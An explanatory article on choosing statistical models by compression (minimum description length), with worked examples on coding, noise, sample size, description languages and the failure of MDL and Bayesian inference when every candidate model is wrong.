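# Choosing models by compression: where it works and where it fails

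## Judging a model by how short it makes the data

The minimum description length principle (MDL) is a rule for choosing between models of the same data. Under MDL, the best model is the one that lets you record the data exactly in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to describe the model itself. A model here is anything that assigns probabilities to possible data, such as a law of physics with an allowance for measurement error, an economist's regression, or a neural network that predicts the next word, and MDL scores them all on the same scale. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the rule in 1978, inspired in part by a 1965 paper by Andrey Kolmogorov. In the 1960s Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin had independently measured the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it.

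### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

A code gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. There are only two strings of length one and four of length two, so a code that gives some messages short codewords must give others long ones. If messages are to follow one another without commas, no codeword may be the beginning of another. The codeword lengths must then satisfy the Kraft inequality, which requires the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords to be at most 1.

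Probabilities are limited in the same way, because they too must sum to 1. Any set of probabilities therefore corresponds to a code, and vice versa, with a symbol of probability p taking log2(1/p) bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one that is nearly certain takes almost none. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence the most important observation of his tutorial.

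Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails takes one bit per toss. The formula gives log2(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for a head and log2(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits for a tail, so the average toss takes 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. A thousand tosses then take about 470 bits instead of 1,000. A single toss can't be written in a fraction of a bit, but a code can approach this average by encoding several tosses together. For example, a code for pairs can use 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads and 111 for two tails. The average pair takes 1.29 bits, or 0.65 bits per toss. Encoding three tosses at a time reduces this to 0.53, and longer blocks can bring it as close to 0.47 as desired.

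Using the wrong probabilities makes the code longer on average. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a code designed for 60% heads averages 0.80 bits a toss. A code designed for 99% heads averages 0.68, mostly because each tail takes 6.6 bits. For any random source, the average is lowest when the assumed probabilities match the real ones, so looking for the shortest code is the same as looking for the best probabilities. Statisticians usually work with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the data, which is the code length with the sign reversed.

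The score favors forecasts that are confident as well as correct. In the draft book *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, Burfoot (2011) imagines a physics lecturer who calculates that a ball will stay in the air for 2 seconds, while a self-styled shaman in her class predicts anything between 1 and 30. The timer reads 2.134 seconds, and the shaman declares victory. But if her forecast is expressed as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and his as a uniform distribution from 1 to 30 seconds, recording the result to the millisecond takes 9.7 bits with her forecast and 14.8 with his.

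No exact code shortens every string. Averaged over all strings of N bits, such a code needs at least N bits, and a code chosen in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses. The image format PNG nevertheless makes photographs 40 to 50% smaller. Burfoot explains that this is possible because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and PNG stores the differences between them. This method fails on random images. A compressor that works on some kind of data therefore reflects a fact about that kind of data that people can discover only by looking at the world.

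It matters that the code is chosen in advance, because anyone who has already seen the data can design a code that records exactly those data as a single 1. The information is then in the code instead of the message, so a fair score has to include it.

### The shortest program

One way to count both the model and whatever it leaves unpredicted is to measure the length of a single computer program that prints the data and then stops. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest such program. Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 bits. If the string repeats 0001, a one-line loop can print it. If it records fair coin tosses, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that quotes it in full. A string with four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern lies in between, at roughly 7,200 bits. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a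 constant, which matters little when the data are long enough.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a string) of every string. If one could, a programmer could add a few lines to make it go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds, say, a billion bits. That program would be well under a billion bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a billion bits can print. Trying out all the short programs does not help either, because some run forever and no general test can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. People can still find some program that prints the data, whose length is an upper bound, and then look for a shorter one. Burfoot calls the true value an "invisible summit". A method for computing it would produce the best theory of physics from a large enough table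 of measurements.

Solomonoff's 1964 theory uses program length to make predictions. Every program that would have printed the observations so far counts as a hypothesis about what comes next. A program of L bits has the weight 2^−L, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. New observations eliminate the programs that would have printed something else. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. Short programs dominate the forecast, but longer ones still contribute. If a computable process produces the data, the forecasts converge on its true probabilities. The total expected squared error then stays finite even over an endless sequence, with a bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for the process. The forecast requires a sum over all programs, which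 nobody can compute exactly, so the theory serves as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Codes that people can use

MDL gets around the obstacle by giving up on programs in general. The analyst picks a restricted family of models, small enough to search, and accepts that some regularities will escape. In the oldest version, the two-part code, the analyst first writes down a hypothesis H and then writes down the data D with the help of H. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

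L(H) + log2(1/P(D|H)),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and P(D|H) is the probability it gives the data. Grünwald explains the trade-off with points on a graph. A straight line is cheap to describe but misses the bend in the points, so it leaves large errors to record. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points goes through every one of them, at the price of all those coefficients. A cubic has small errors and a short description.

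A record of forty days' weather is small enough to work through in full. Let D stand for a dry day and W for a wet one:

DDDDDD WWWW DDDDDDD WWWWW DDD WWWWWW DDDDD WWWW

The analyst compares three hypotheses. "Even chance" gives rain a probability of 1/2 every day. "Persistence" gives each day a fixed probability of repeating the previous day's weather. "Three-day memory" lets the chance of rain depend on the previous three days, so it needs eight probabilities, one for each possible history. The analyst uses 4 bits to state each probability in sixteenths. Any day without enough history for a hypothesis to apply takes one bit.

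Under persistence the weather repeats 32 times and changes 7 times, so the best available probability of a repeat is 13/16. A repeat then costs 0.30 bits and a change 2.42. With one bit for the opening day, the data take 27.5 bits. The same arithmetic for all three hypotheses gives these totals:

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
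| Persistence | 4 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| Three-day memory | 32 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

Three-day memory fits the record best because it captures the fact that every spell of weather lasts at least three days. But it takes 28 more bits to describe than persistence and saves fewer than 3 bits on the data, so overall it does worse than assuming no pattern at all. If the same pattern continued, the saving would grow each day while the model's description stayed the same length, and three-day memory would overtake persistence after about 310 days. This is why Grünwald defends the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, which doesn't require believing that the world is simple.

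The weak point of the two-part code is L(H), because the formula does not specify how to write hypotheses down, and different notations give different totals. Counting adjustable parameters does not solve this problem. Grünwald reports a simulation with two laws of psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on its stimulus. Fechner's law is a logarithm and Stevens's law is a power, and each has two parameters. Researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the trials, although it had produced none of the data, because its curve can take more shapes. Later versions of MDL therefore penalize a family of models for the number of distinguishable patterns it can fit. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, present the resulting theory as an extension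 of both Bayesian statistics and methods that subtract a complexity penalty from the log-likelihood.

The prequential code avoids writing down the hypothesis. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a starting model and a method for updating it. The sender encodes the first item with the model's starting probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both update the model on that item. They now have identical probabilities for the second item, and they repeat the process until all the data is sent. The total length is the sum, over all items, of log2(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave each item after learning from those before it.

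For the weather record, a simple way to learn persistence is Laplace's rule, which gives another repeat the probability (r + 1)/(r + c + 2) after r repeats and c changes. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first repeat takes one bit. The next two take 0.58 and 0.42 bits, and the first change, which comes after five repeats, takes 2.8. The whole record takes 30.2 bits, slightly less than with the two-part code. If both parties learn the eight probabilities of three-day memory in the same way, the record takes 35.3 bits. This is far below the 56.7 bits of the two-part code, partly because histories that never occur, such as wet-dry-wet, now add nothing to the length. Persistence still gives the shorter code, but by a much smaller margin, because code length depends on the coding scheme as well as the model.

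The extra bits for the model are in the early predictions, which the method makes before it has learned much. With the best fixed probability, chosen in hindsight, the persistence code would take 27.5 bits for the data. It takes 2.7 bits more because it has to learn that probability along the way. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the regret. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) plots the number of bits each item takes against the number of items already seen, and the regret is the area between that curve and its final level.

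This makes the prequential code the natural choice for neural networks, which can have billions of parameters. A plain two-part code would use far more bits to describe the network than the data. The prequential length depends on the learning algorithm and carries no separate penalty for size. That is an advantage, according to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), because the relation between a network's parameter count and its effective complexity is unclear. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, tested the code on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its 60,000 training labels would take about 199,000 bits to encode if all ten digits were treated as equally likely. A network that learned as it went reduced this to 4,100 bits, about 2% as many, and classified 99.5% of new digits correctly.

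Yang and colleagues looked at the regret alone, on two collections of small photographs called CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found that it correlated above 0.9 with the networks' generalisation error, meaning how much worse a network does on new pictures than on its training pictures. They also proved that for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the bits needed to describe the trained network. This is good evidence that short codes and good predictions on new cases go together, but the setting is favourable. Sender and receiver already have the pictures, so the code only has to convey the labels, which are short and contain only what the researcher wants to know.

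### A contest between compressors

Daniel Burfoot wanted to compress the pictures themselves. He posted a series of essays on the forum LessWrong in 2010 and expanded them into his draft book in 2011. His compression rate method turns the two-part code into a procedure for a whole science. Researchers collect a very large database about some phenomenon and share it. Anyone with a theory builds it into a program that compresses the database and restores it exactly. The theory's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program, and the theory with the lowest score is considered the best until another scores lower.

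The size of the program has to count because otherwise a theory could win by fitting a vast number of parameters to the data. Burfoot illustrates this with the same lecturer. An explosion has destroyed the only apparatus for her experiment, so she tests her theory on the surviving measurements and compresses them from 870 billion bits to 3.3 billion. A rival compresses them to 2.1 billion, but his theory has a vast number of parameters fitted to those measurements, and the program that contains them takes 6.7 billion bits. This brings the rival's total to 8.8 billion bits, so the lecturer's theory stands.

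Burfoot thought that artificial intelligence research progressed slowly because its fields had no decisive way to reject a bad theory. He complained on the forum that a famous computer vision paper tested its method on about four images and left readers to check the results by eye. A contest to compress a huge collection of photographs would replace such judgments with a number. Burfoot's forum post *Significance of Compression Rate Method* (2010) lists the theories that such contests would force people to develop. Video from a highway camera would require theories of hubcaps, windshields and types of car, recordings from treetops would require theories of birdsong, and tables of prices and interest rates would require theories of economics. A linguist could prove the worth of a favourite theory of grammar by setting a compression record on a large body of English text.

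Burfoot worked out the beginning of the linguistic case with the sentence "John went to the liquor store and bought a bottle of", to be completed by a four-letter word. Spelling the word letter by letter takes 4 × log2(26), or about 19 bits. With a dictionary that lists, say, 4,000 four-letter words, it takes about 12. Grammar narrows the choice to nouns, and knowledge of bottles narrows it to liquids, so the number of bits falls as the program contains more of what an English speaker knows. Burfoot assumed that the concepts that help with practical tasks also help with compression, and he called this the Reusability Hypothesis. The database had to be enormous because an elaborate theory takes many bits to write down, and only a great deal of data lets it save more bits than that.

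Some of his readers on the forum were not persuaded. One asked for a real case in which the method had done much better than others. The most searching complaint was that the method is lossless. The program must restore every bit of the database, so a theory is also judged on detail that nobody cares about. One reader doubted that even a human-level account of what an image shows would improve its lossless compression, and predicted that the contest would mostly encourage work on general-purpose data compression. Another preferred lossy compression, which discards whatever is irrelevant to the purpose at hand. JPEG, for example, discards image detail that viewers hardly notice, which makes its files far smaller.

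Defenders replied that adding a list of corrections makes any lossy method lossless, so a real regularity still shortens the total. Burfoot conceded that the method might fail at first on arbitrary images, but hoped it would work on restricted data such as the highway video, where most of the variation comes from cars. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book in Bayesian Investor's *science as compression* (2016), had found lossy compression more natural but later agreed that lossless compression is the right way to compare theories. He still expected that compressing his own database of companies and share prices would yield "lots of nearly useless knowledge", such as the resemblance between Wells Fargo and Bank of America.

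The corrections argument shows that knowing what a picture contains can save some bits, but not that the saving will be noticeable in the score. A photograph of a million pixels has three million colour values, so an exact record at 3 bits each takes nine million bits. Identifying the main object from a list of a thousand kinds takes ten. Two models of photographs could differ by a hundred thousand bits over the grain of the camera's sensor and by ten over what the picture shows, and the total would favour the model that predicts grain better. The same score is very unlikely to mislead for a table of falling times, where one short law accounts for nearly everything in the measurements. When does a shorter code mean a better model, and better for what purpose?

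## What noise does to the comparison

Noise is the part of the data that a given observer, with given inputs and computing power, cannot predict. Share prices contain far more of it than falling times do, but pure noise adds the same number of bits to every model's total, so it doesn't explain why compression sometimes fails to pick out the better model. If someone adds the results of a million fair coin tosses to a table of falling times, encoding the tosses takes one bit each under every theory of falling bodies, and every total rises by a million bits. The differences between the totals don't change, so the best theory still has the shortest code.

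Noise in the measurements themselves also cancels. A model's average code length is the entropy of the source, which is the number of bits per observation that even the true probabilities would need, plus the waste from using the wrong probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the code designed for 60% heads takes 0.80 bits a toss, made up of 0.47 bits of entropy and 0.33 bits of waste. The entropy is the same for every model, so ranking models by average code length ranks them by waste. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) explains this in terms of log-likelihood.

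With unlimited data, noise could never rank worse probabilities above better ones. But real data are limited and real models are all somewhat wrong, so noise does harm in three ways. It reduces the number of bits that a correct theory saves, it leaves the choice between close theories to chance, and it lets a model save bits by describing the noise instead of the subject.

### How many observations a law needs

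Most of the arithmetic depends on R², the share of the variance in an outcome that a model's predictions account for. At an R² of 0.75, the errors that remain have a quarter of the original variance and so half the original spread. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), halving the spread saves exactly one bit per observation, because the code has to pick out each value from a range half as wide. In general the spread shrinks by a factor of √(1 − R²), and the model saves

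½ · log2(1/(1 − R²)) bits per observation.

It doesn't matter how precisely the observer records the values, because extra decimal places add the same number of bits with or without the model. *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors* (Huffmann and Mittelbach, 2021) gives the same expression, in natural logarithms, for the information one Gaussian quantity carries about another.

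Suppose a law takes 100 bits to write down. Under MDL, it has to save more than that on the data to beat having no law.

| R² of the law | Bits saved per observation | Observations needed to save 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.32 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 0.161 | 620 |
| 0.01 | 0.0072 | 13,800 |

A physics student can collect thirty observations in an afternoon, but in a study of how people's lives turn out, where an R² of 0.2 is a good result, each observation requires another person. When R² is small, a law saves about 0.72 × R² bits per observation, so a law with a tenth of the R² needs ten times as many observations to save the same number of bits. Measurement error has a steeper effect. If the errors are already much larger than the signal and then become ten times as large, R² falls to about a hundredth of its value, and the law needs about a hundred times as many observations.

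Adjustable constants add a little to the description length. More data justify stating a constant more precisely, and the usual approximation is ½ · log2(N) bits per constant for N observations, or about five bits for a thousand observations. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) derive this approximation from probability theory in *Bayesian symbolic regression*. Stating the theory itself usually takes most of the bits. The elaborate theories that Burfoot hoped for might take a million bits, and at an R² of 0.01 a theory of that size would need 138 million observations to save as many bits as it takes to state.

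### When chance decides

A theory is usually compared with another theory rather than with no theory. Raising R² from 0.99 to 0.995 halves the remaining variance, which saves half a bit per observation. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.21 reduces the remaining variance from 0.80 to 0.79, which saves 0.009 bits. The saving also varies between observations, since the better theory's prediction is sometimes further from the recorded value. When the average saving is tiny, this variation can easily hide it.

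A common rule is to trust a gap once it exceeds twice its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap's chance fluctuations. To see how much data this takes, let q be the share of the remaining variance that the better theory removes. For the step from 0.99 to 0.995, q is 0.5. For the step from 0.20 to 0.21, it is 0.01/0.80, or 0.0125. The average saving per observation is g = ½ · ln(1/(1 − q)), measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit that equals 1.44 bits. For Gaussian errors, Huffmann and Mittelbach show that the variance of the saving around this average is simply q. After n observations the average saving therefore has a standard error of √(q/n), and it exceeds twice that when

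n > 4q/g².

For the step from 0.99 to 0.995, g is 0.347 nats, so 17 observations are enough. For the step from 0.20 to 0.21, g is 0.0063 nats, and about 1,300 observations are needed. When q is small, the formula is close to 16/q. The formula is a fixed-variance approximation, which treats the size of each theory's errors as known in advance. Analysts normally have to estimate that size from the same data, so they should expect to need more observations.

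MDL picks the theory with the lower total, even when the difference is less than two standard errors. Suppose the step from 0.20 to 0.21 takes one extra constant. After about 500 observations, the constant saves about 4.5 bits on average, which is roughly what it takes to encode. The saving has a standard error of 3.6 bits, so around half of all samples of that size would still favour the theory without the constant.

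The figure of 1,300 assumes that the analyst scores both theories on the same observations. Much of the noise then cancels, because an observation that lies far from both predictions takes many bits to encode under either theory. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation* and similar guides to comparing models use this fact.

In one example from *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015), the gap between two models was 10.2 nats with a paired standard error of 5.1, which only just meets the rule. If two teams instead scored the theories with R² of 0.20 and 0.21 on separate samples, none of the noise would cancel, and each team would need about 100,000 observations.

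Even the paired standard error is often too small. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) studied a method that fits a model to all the observations but one, scores its prediction of the one left out, and repeats this for every observation. They found the standard error unreliable when there are few observations, when the data contain outliers that neither model allows for, and when the two models make similar predictions. In one set of simulations, they compared two models of nearly equal merit on 2,000 data sets of 128 observations each. The estimated gap and the true gap had a strong negative correlation, so the samples on which a model scored best relative to the other tended to be those that left it worse at predicting new data. Similar predictions are normal in noise-dominated data, where the predictable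 part is a small share of the variation, so 1,300 observations is a minimum.

Comparing many models at once makes noise a bigger problem, because the best score is partly due to luck. If a hundred equally good models had scores that varied independently, the best score would typically be about 2.5 standard errors above the average.

### Gaining bits by describing the errors

More data would eventually settle both of these problems, but it doesn't help when a model wins by describing the errors well. Code length scores a whole probability distribution, including its assumptions about how large the errors are and how often large ones occur. Hanson and Fu, in *Applications of MDL to Selected Families of Models*, note that a model is incomplete until the analyst specifies its error distribution, and that MDL can in theory distinguish two identical laws with different error distributions.

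This does no harm if all the competing models describe the errors in the same way. *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts* shows that the log-likelihood and the mean squared error always give the same ranking of two forecasts with Gaussian errors of the same fixed spread. The two measures can give different rankings when the forecasts describe their errors differently.

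Deshpande and colleagues generated 100,000 points along a straight line through the origin, with errors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and more extreme values. One model had the right kind of line but assumed Gaussian errors. The other assumed Laplace errors, but its line had to cross the vertical axis at 0.45 instead of 0. On 395,000 new points, the model with the wrong line had the better log-likelihood (−1.389 nats per point against −1.420, with a standard error of 0.002) but made worse predictions, with a typical error of 1.025 against 1.000.

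The wrong error distribution added about 0.11 bits per point to the Gaussian model's code length, while the wrong line added about 0.06 to its rival's. The difference of 0.045 bits is five times what a theory gains by raising R² from 0.20 to 0.21. As noise grows, a misplaced line adds fewer bits, but using a Gaussian in place of a Laplace distribution adds the same number, because that penalty depends only on the shape of the errors. In noise-dominated data, therefore, a better description of the errors can easily save more bits than a better account of the subject. Photographs leave a lot of room for this, since much of their code length encodes pixel noise.

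Misjudging the size of the errors can have the same effect. In another example from Deshpande and colleagues, the data followed a sine wave. One model fit the wave well, with a typical error of 0.36, but the researchers had fixed its noise setting far too high. A second model missed the wave altogether, with a typical error of 0.74, but got a much better log-likelihood because its uncertainty estimate was more accurate. The first model's noise setting was artificial, so the example shows only that such a reversal is possible. An analyst could have avoided it by letting the first model estimate its own noise.

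Neural networks can have a related problem during training. Researchers often train a network to output both a prediction and an expected error for each input, scoring it by log-likelihood. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, tried this on a sine wave of height 0.4 with very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). After ten million training steps, the network still had not learned part of the wave. A network trained only to minimise squared error reached the best possible fit in a hundred thousand steps.

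This happens because training divides each point's influence on the prediction by the variance the network currently expects there. Where the fit is poor, the expected variance rises, the point's influence weakens, and the fit stays poor. The network ends up treating a learnable pattern as noise. In one data set about moving objects, the neglected points were the most important ones because they recorded the objects' interactions. The true curve would still have achieved the best log-likelihood, so the fault here lies in the training procedure, not the score. But anyone who saw only the finished network could mistake its large expected errors for noise in the data.

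### When the true law stops being the shortest description

The combined effect is easiest to see when the true law is known. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) generated data from known formulas, added Gaussian noise, and checked whether the true formula gave the shortest description. They assumed Gaussian errors for every candidate formula, so none could get a shorter description from a better noise model.

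Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues used two formulas, each with two input variables. One was c₁x₁(c₂ + x₂)cos(x₁), where c₁ and c₂ are adjustable constants. The data sets had 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 points, and the researchers made 40 at each level of noise. A program then searched for the formula with the shortest total description. The length of the part describing the formula itself depended on its operations, such as addition or cosine, and on how common these are in a collection of real equations. The researchers called the true formula learnable from a data set if the search found no formula with a shorter total description.

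The change from learnable to unlearnable was abrupt. With 100 points from the cosine formula, the true formula was always the shortest when the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.6. Above that level, some data sets had a shorter alternative, and above 2, almost all of them did. The search rarely found trivial formulas, such as a constant that ignores both inputs, below a noise level of 2, but above 3, these and other very simple formulas made up most of its results.

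The researchers also used the shortest formula to predict new data. The typical error of such predictions can't be smaller than the noise. At low noise it was no larger, because the search had found the true formula. At high noise the predictions were again about as good as possible, although the formula was wrong. They were clearly worse only near the transition between the two, where the search found the true formula for some data sets but not others. Small neural networks predicted equally well at high noise, but at low noise their errors stopped shrinking because they could only interpolate between the training points.

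The position of the transition follows from comparing two descriptions, one using the true formula and one using a constant. They are equally long at a noise level of about

s ≈ [⟨δ²⟩N / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)]^½.

The symbols are:

- s, the standard deviation of the noise at the transition
- ⟨δ²⟩, the variance of the true formula's values over the range of inputs, which is what a constant fails to predict
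- N, the number of data points
- Δ, the number of extra nats it takes to write down the true formula instead of the constant
- k, the number of adjustable constants in the true formula (the 1 subtracted from it is for the trivial formula's own constant)

This is the break-even calculation again. Since R² is ⟨δ²⟩/(⟨δ²⟩ + s²), the two descriptions are equally long when

N · ½ · ln(1/(1 − R²)) = Δ + ½(k − 1) ln N.

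The left side is what the true formula saves on the data, and the right side is what it adds to the description. The expression for s approximates this equation best when N is large.

For example, suppose a formula has two constants, its values have a variance of 1, and it takes 10 nats (about 14 bits) more to describe than a constant. With 100 points, the denominator is 20 + 4.6 = 24.6, so s is √(100/24.6), or 2.0. The formula stops being the shortest description when the noise is twice as large as the signal, at an R² of about 0.20. (Solving the equation without the approximation gives 0.22.) With 400 points, this happens when the noise is 3.9 times as large as the signal and R² is 0.06. With 10,000 points, the figures are 18.5 and 0.003. Quadrupling the data roughly doubles the noise level at which this happens, so with enough data the formula is the shortest description at any finite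 noise level.

The threshold is an upper limit because some formula of intermediate length may beat the true one at a lower noise level than the constant does. In the simulations, it was still close to the actual transition. With each noise level divided by the predicted threshold, the results for both formulas and all five sample sizes fell on roughly the same curve.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that past the threshold, no method can identify the true law from the data alone. The phrase "from the data alone" matters because Δ depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. A physicist with independent reasons to expect a particular formula could assign it a shorter description, and would then need less data to confirm it. Near the threshold, many different formulas have almost the same total length, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that this is the usual situation with real data. An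 analyst who publishes only the formula with the shortest total length may then be leaving out many others that would have done about as well.

Missing the true formula often makes predictions only slightly worse. In the example with 100 points, a constant has errors about 12% larger than the true formula's at the threshold, and only 0.5% larger once the noise is ten times the signal. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo therefore consider it reasonable that their method chooses too simple a formula when noise is high. They tested it on a straight line at several noise levels, alongside a popular equation-finding program that doesn't use description length. At high noise, the other program chose elaborate curves that followed the noise, even with 1,000 points. When the data were a constant plus noise, that program chose a needlessly complex formula every time, while the description-length method always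 chose the constant.

Predicting single observations is a lenient test, however. Suppose the noise is ten times as large as the signal, and a government wants to know the average outcome for 10,000 people in the same circumstances. Averaging reduces the noise to a tenth of the signal, so the law now accounts for most of the average outcome, even though it made almost no difference to any single prediction.

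## Failures that noise does not cause

Comparing code lengths can mislead even when the data are clean or plentiful. The result depends on the language used to describe the models, which models the analyst included, and the length of the record. A model that compresses the observations as well as any other can still be wrong about the effects of an intervention.

### The choice of language

By the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of a string's shortest program by at most a constant. A program in language A will run in language B if the programmer puts an interpreter for A in front of it. The shortest program in B is therefore longer than the shortest in A by at most the length of that interpreter, which is the same for every string.

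With a small sample, the constant can decide the result. Suppose an interpreter for either language, written in the other, takes a kilobyte (8,000 bits). Changing languages could then add 8,000 bits to one theory's description and remove 8,000 from its rival's, so a theory that leads in one language is certain to lead in the other only if its lead exceeds 16,000 bits. A theory that raises R² from 0.20 to 0.21 saves 0.009 bits per observation, so it needs about 1.8 million observations to build that lead. Grünwald warns that with small samples, the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax.

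The forty-day weather record shows how this can happen. Three-day memory took 56.7 bits and persistence took 31.5, mostly because three-day memory's eight probabilities took 32 bits to write down. But a weather service with long experience of the local climate might already have a four-bit symbol for those eight probabilities. In its notation, three-day memory takes 28.7 bits and wins. More data resolves this kind of disagreement, and after about 310 days three-day memory wins in the original notation too.

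The weather service's notation is fair only if it existed before the forty days began, so in practical MDL the analyst fixes the code in advance. To make the choice of code less arbitrary, the analyst can use a minimax code. The standard example, the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code, minimises the most by which its code length can exceed that of the family member that fits best in hindsight (*Theory as data compression*, 2026).

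Two tosses of a coin of unknown bias show how NML works. If both tosses land heads, the best-fitting coin always lands heads, which gives that result a probability of 1. Two tails likewise get a probability of 1. If the tosses differ, the best-fitting coin is fair, which gives each order a probability of 1/4. These four numbers add up to 2.5 rather than 1, so NML divides each by 2.5, which gives 0.4 for two heads, 0.4 for two tails and 0.1 for each mixed order. Whatever the result, the NML code is log2(2.5), or about 1.3, bits longer than the best-fitting coin's code, and any other code has a larger gap for at least one result. According to *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023), a model family gets a short NML code only if it fits the actual data well and would not have fitted many other data sets well.

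The NML code is the same whether the analyst describes coins by their probability of heads or by their odds. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, point out that minimum message length, a close relative of MDL that uses two-part codes, also has this property. The analyst still has to choose the family, however, and Grünwald and Roos note that for many common families, including bell curves with an unknown mean, the sum that NML divides by is infinite. The analyst then has to favour some parameter values over others, so the code again depends partly on judgment.

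With neural networks, the architecture can act as the description language. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) build a two-part code in which a pattern has a short description if many settings of the network's weights produce nearly the same predictions. If a thousandth of all possible settings do this, the description takes about 10 bits. Their theorem about the code's length assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true probabilities exactly. Real models rarely meet that condition, and code length can behave quite differently when they don't.

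### When every candidate is wrong

Bayesian inference assigns each candidate model a starting probability and multiplies it by the probability of the data under that model. In bits, a candidate's score is log2(1/starting probability) plus the code length of the data under that model. This sum is the length of a two-part code, so Bayesian inference and MDL tend to fail in the same cases.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, start with a coin and two candidate models, one that gives heads a probability of 20% and one that gives it 80%. Each head favours the 80% model by two bits, and each tail favours the 20% model by the same amount. If the coin is fair, both models are equally bad. Yet in more than a third of runs of 100 tosses, either heads or tails leads by at least 55 to 45. The gap between the models is then at least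 20 bits, which a Bayesian would read as odds of a million to one. With 10,000 tosses, a gap of 200 bits is about as common, so more data makes the analyst more confident in a choice that has no basis.

If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% candidate is closer to the truth and eventually wins, but after 50 tosses it does not lead in about one run in ten. An analyst with only two candidates just needs more data, but with infinitely many candidates, even unlimited data may not be enough. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford proved this for programs that sort examples into two classes.

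In their construction, each example has a label, 0 or 1, and an endless list of features that are also 0 or 1. Each candidate classifier outputs the value of one feature as its prediction. One good classifier is wrong 20% of the time. All the others are right on "easy" examples and guess at random on "hard" ones. If 60% of examples are hard, these bad classifiers are wrong 30% of the time.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard. Each bad classifier has a 2^−600 chance of getting all the hard ones right, so one of the first 2^600 or so probably gets every example right. Specifying that classifier takes a little over 600 bits, and there are no errors to encode. Specifying the good classifier takes almost no bits, but encoding which 200 examples it gets wrong takes about 717. MDL therefore picks a bad classifier. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of examples, so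 MDL keeps picking bad classifiers however many examples there are, although the one it picks changes.

MDL fails here because its code falsely assumes that a classifier's errors are equally likely on every example. If that were true of the good classifier, Bayesian inference would eventually find that classifier. In the worst case that Grünwald and Langford constructed, MDL ends up with an error rate of almost 36% when a classifier with a 20% error rate was available. Their proof needs an infinite set of classifiers and a code that uses few bits for classifiers far down the list.

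They also give a rule that does find the best classifier in the end. It picks the lowest value of

error rate on the sample + √[(ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m],

where P is the classifier's starting probability and m is the number of examples. For the 1,000 examples above, this comes to about 0.26 for the good classifier and 0.46 for the lucky one. The rule still penalises long descriptions, but it counts errors directly instead of converting them into bits.

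Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar failure in simulations of ordinary regression. In one version, half the points lay exactly at the origin and the other half were scattered around the line y = 0. The candidates were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all assuming the same amount of noise everywhere. The right answer was the flat line, but with 100 points standard Bayesian inference produced a wavy curve. The inference did well once the researchers removed the points at the origin, even though they lay exactly on the correct line. In another version, only four of the 50 input variables mattered, and the squared error of standard Bayesian inference over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best candidate.

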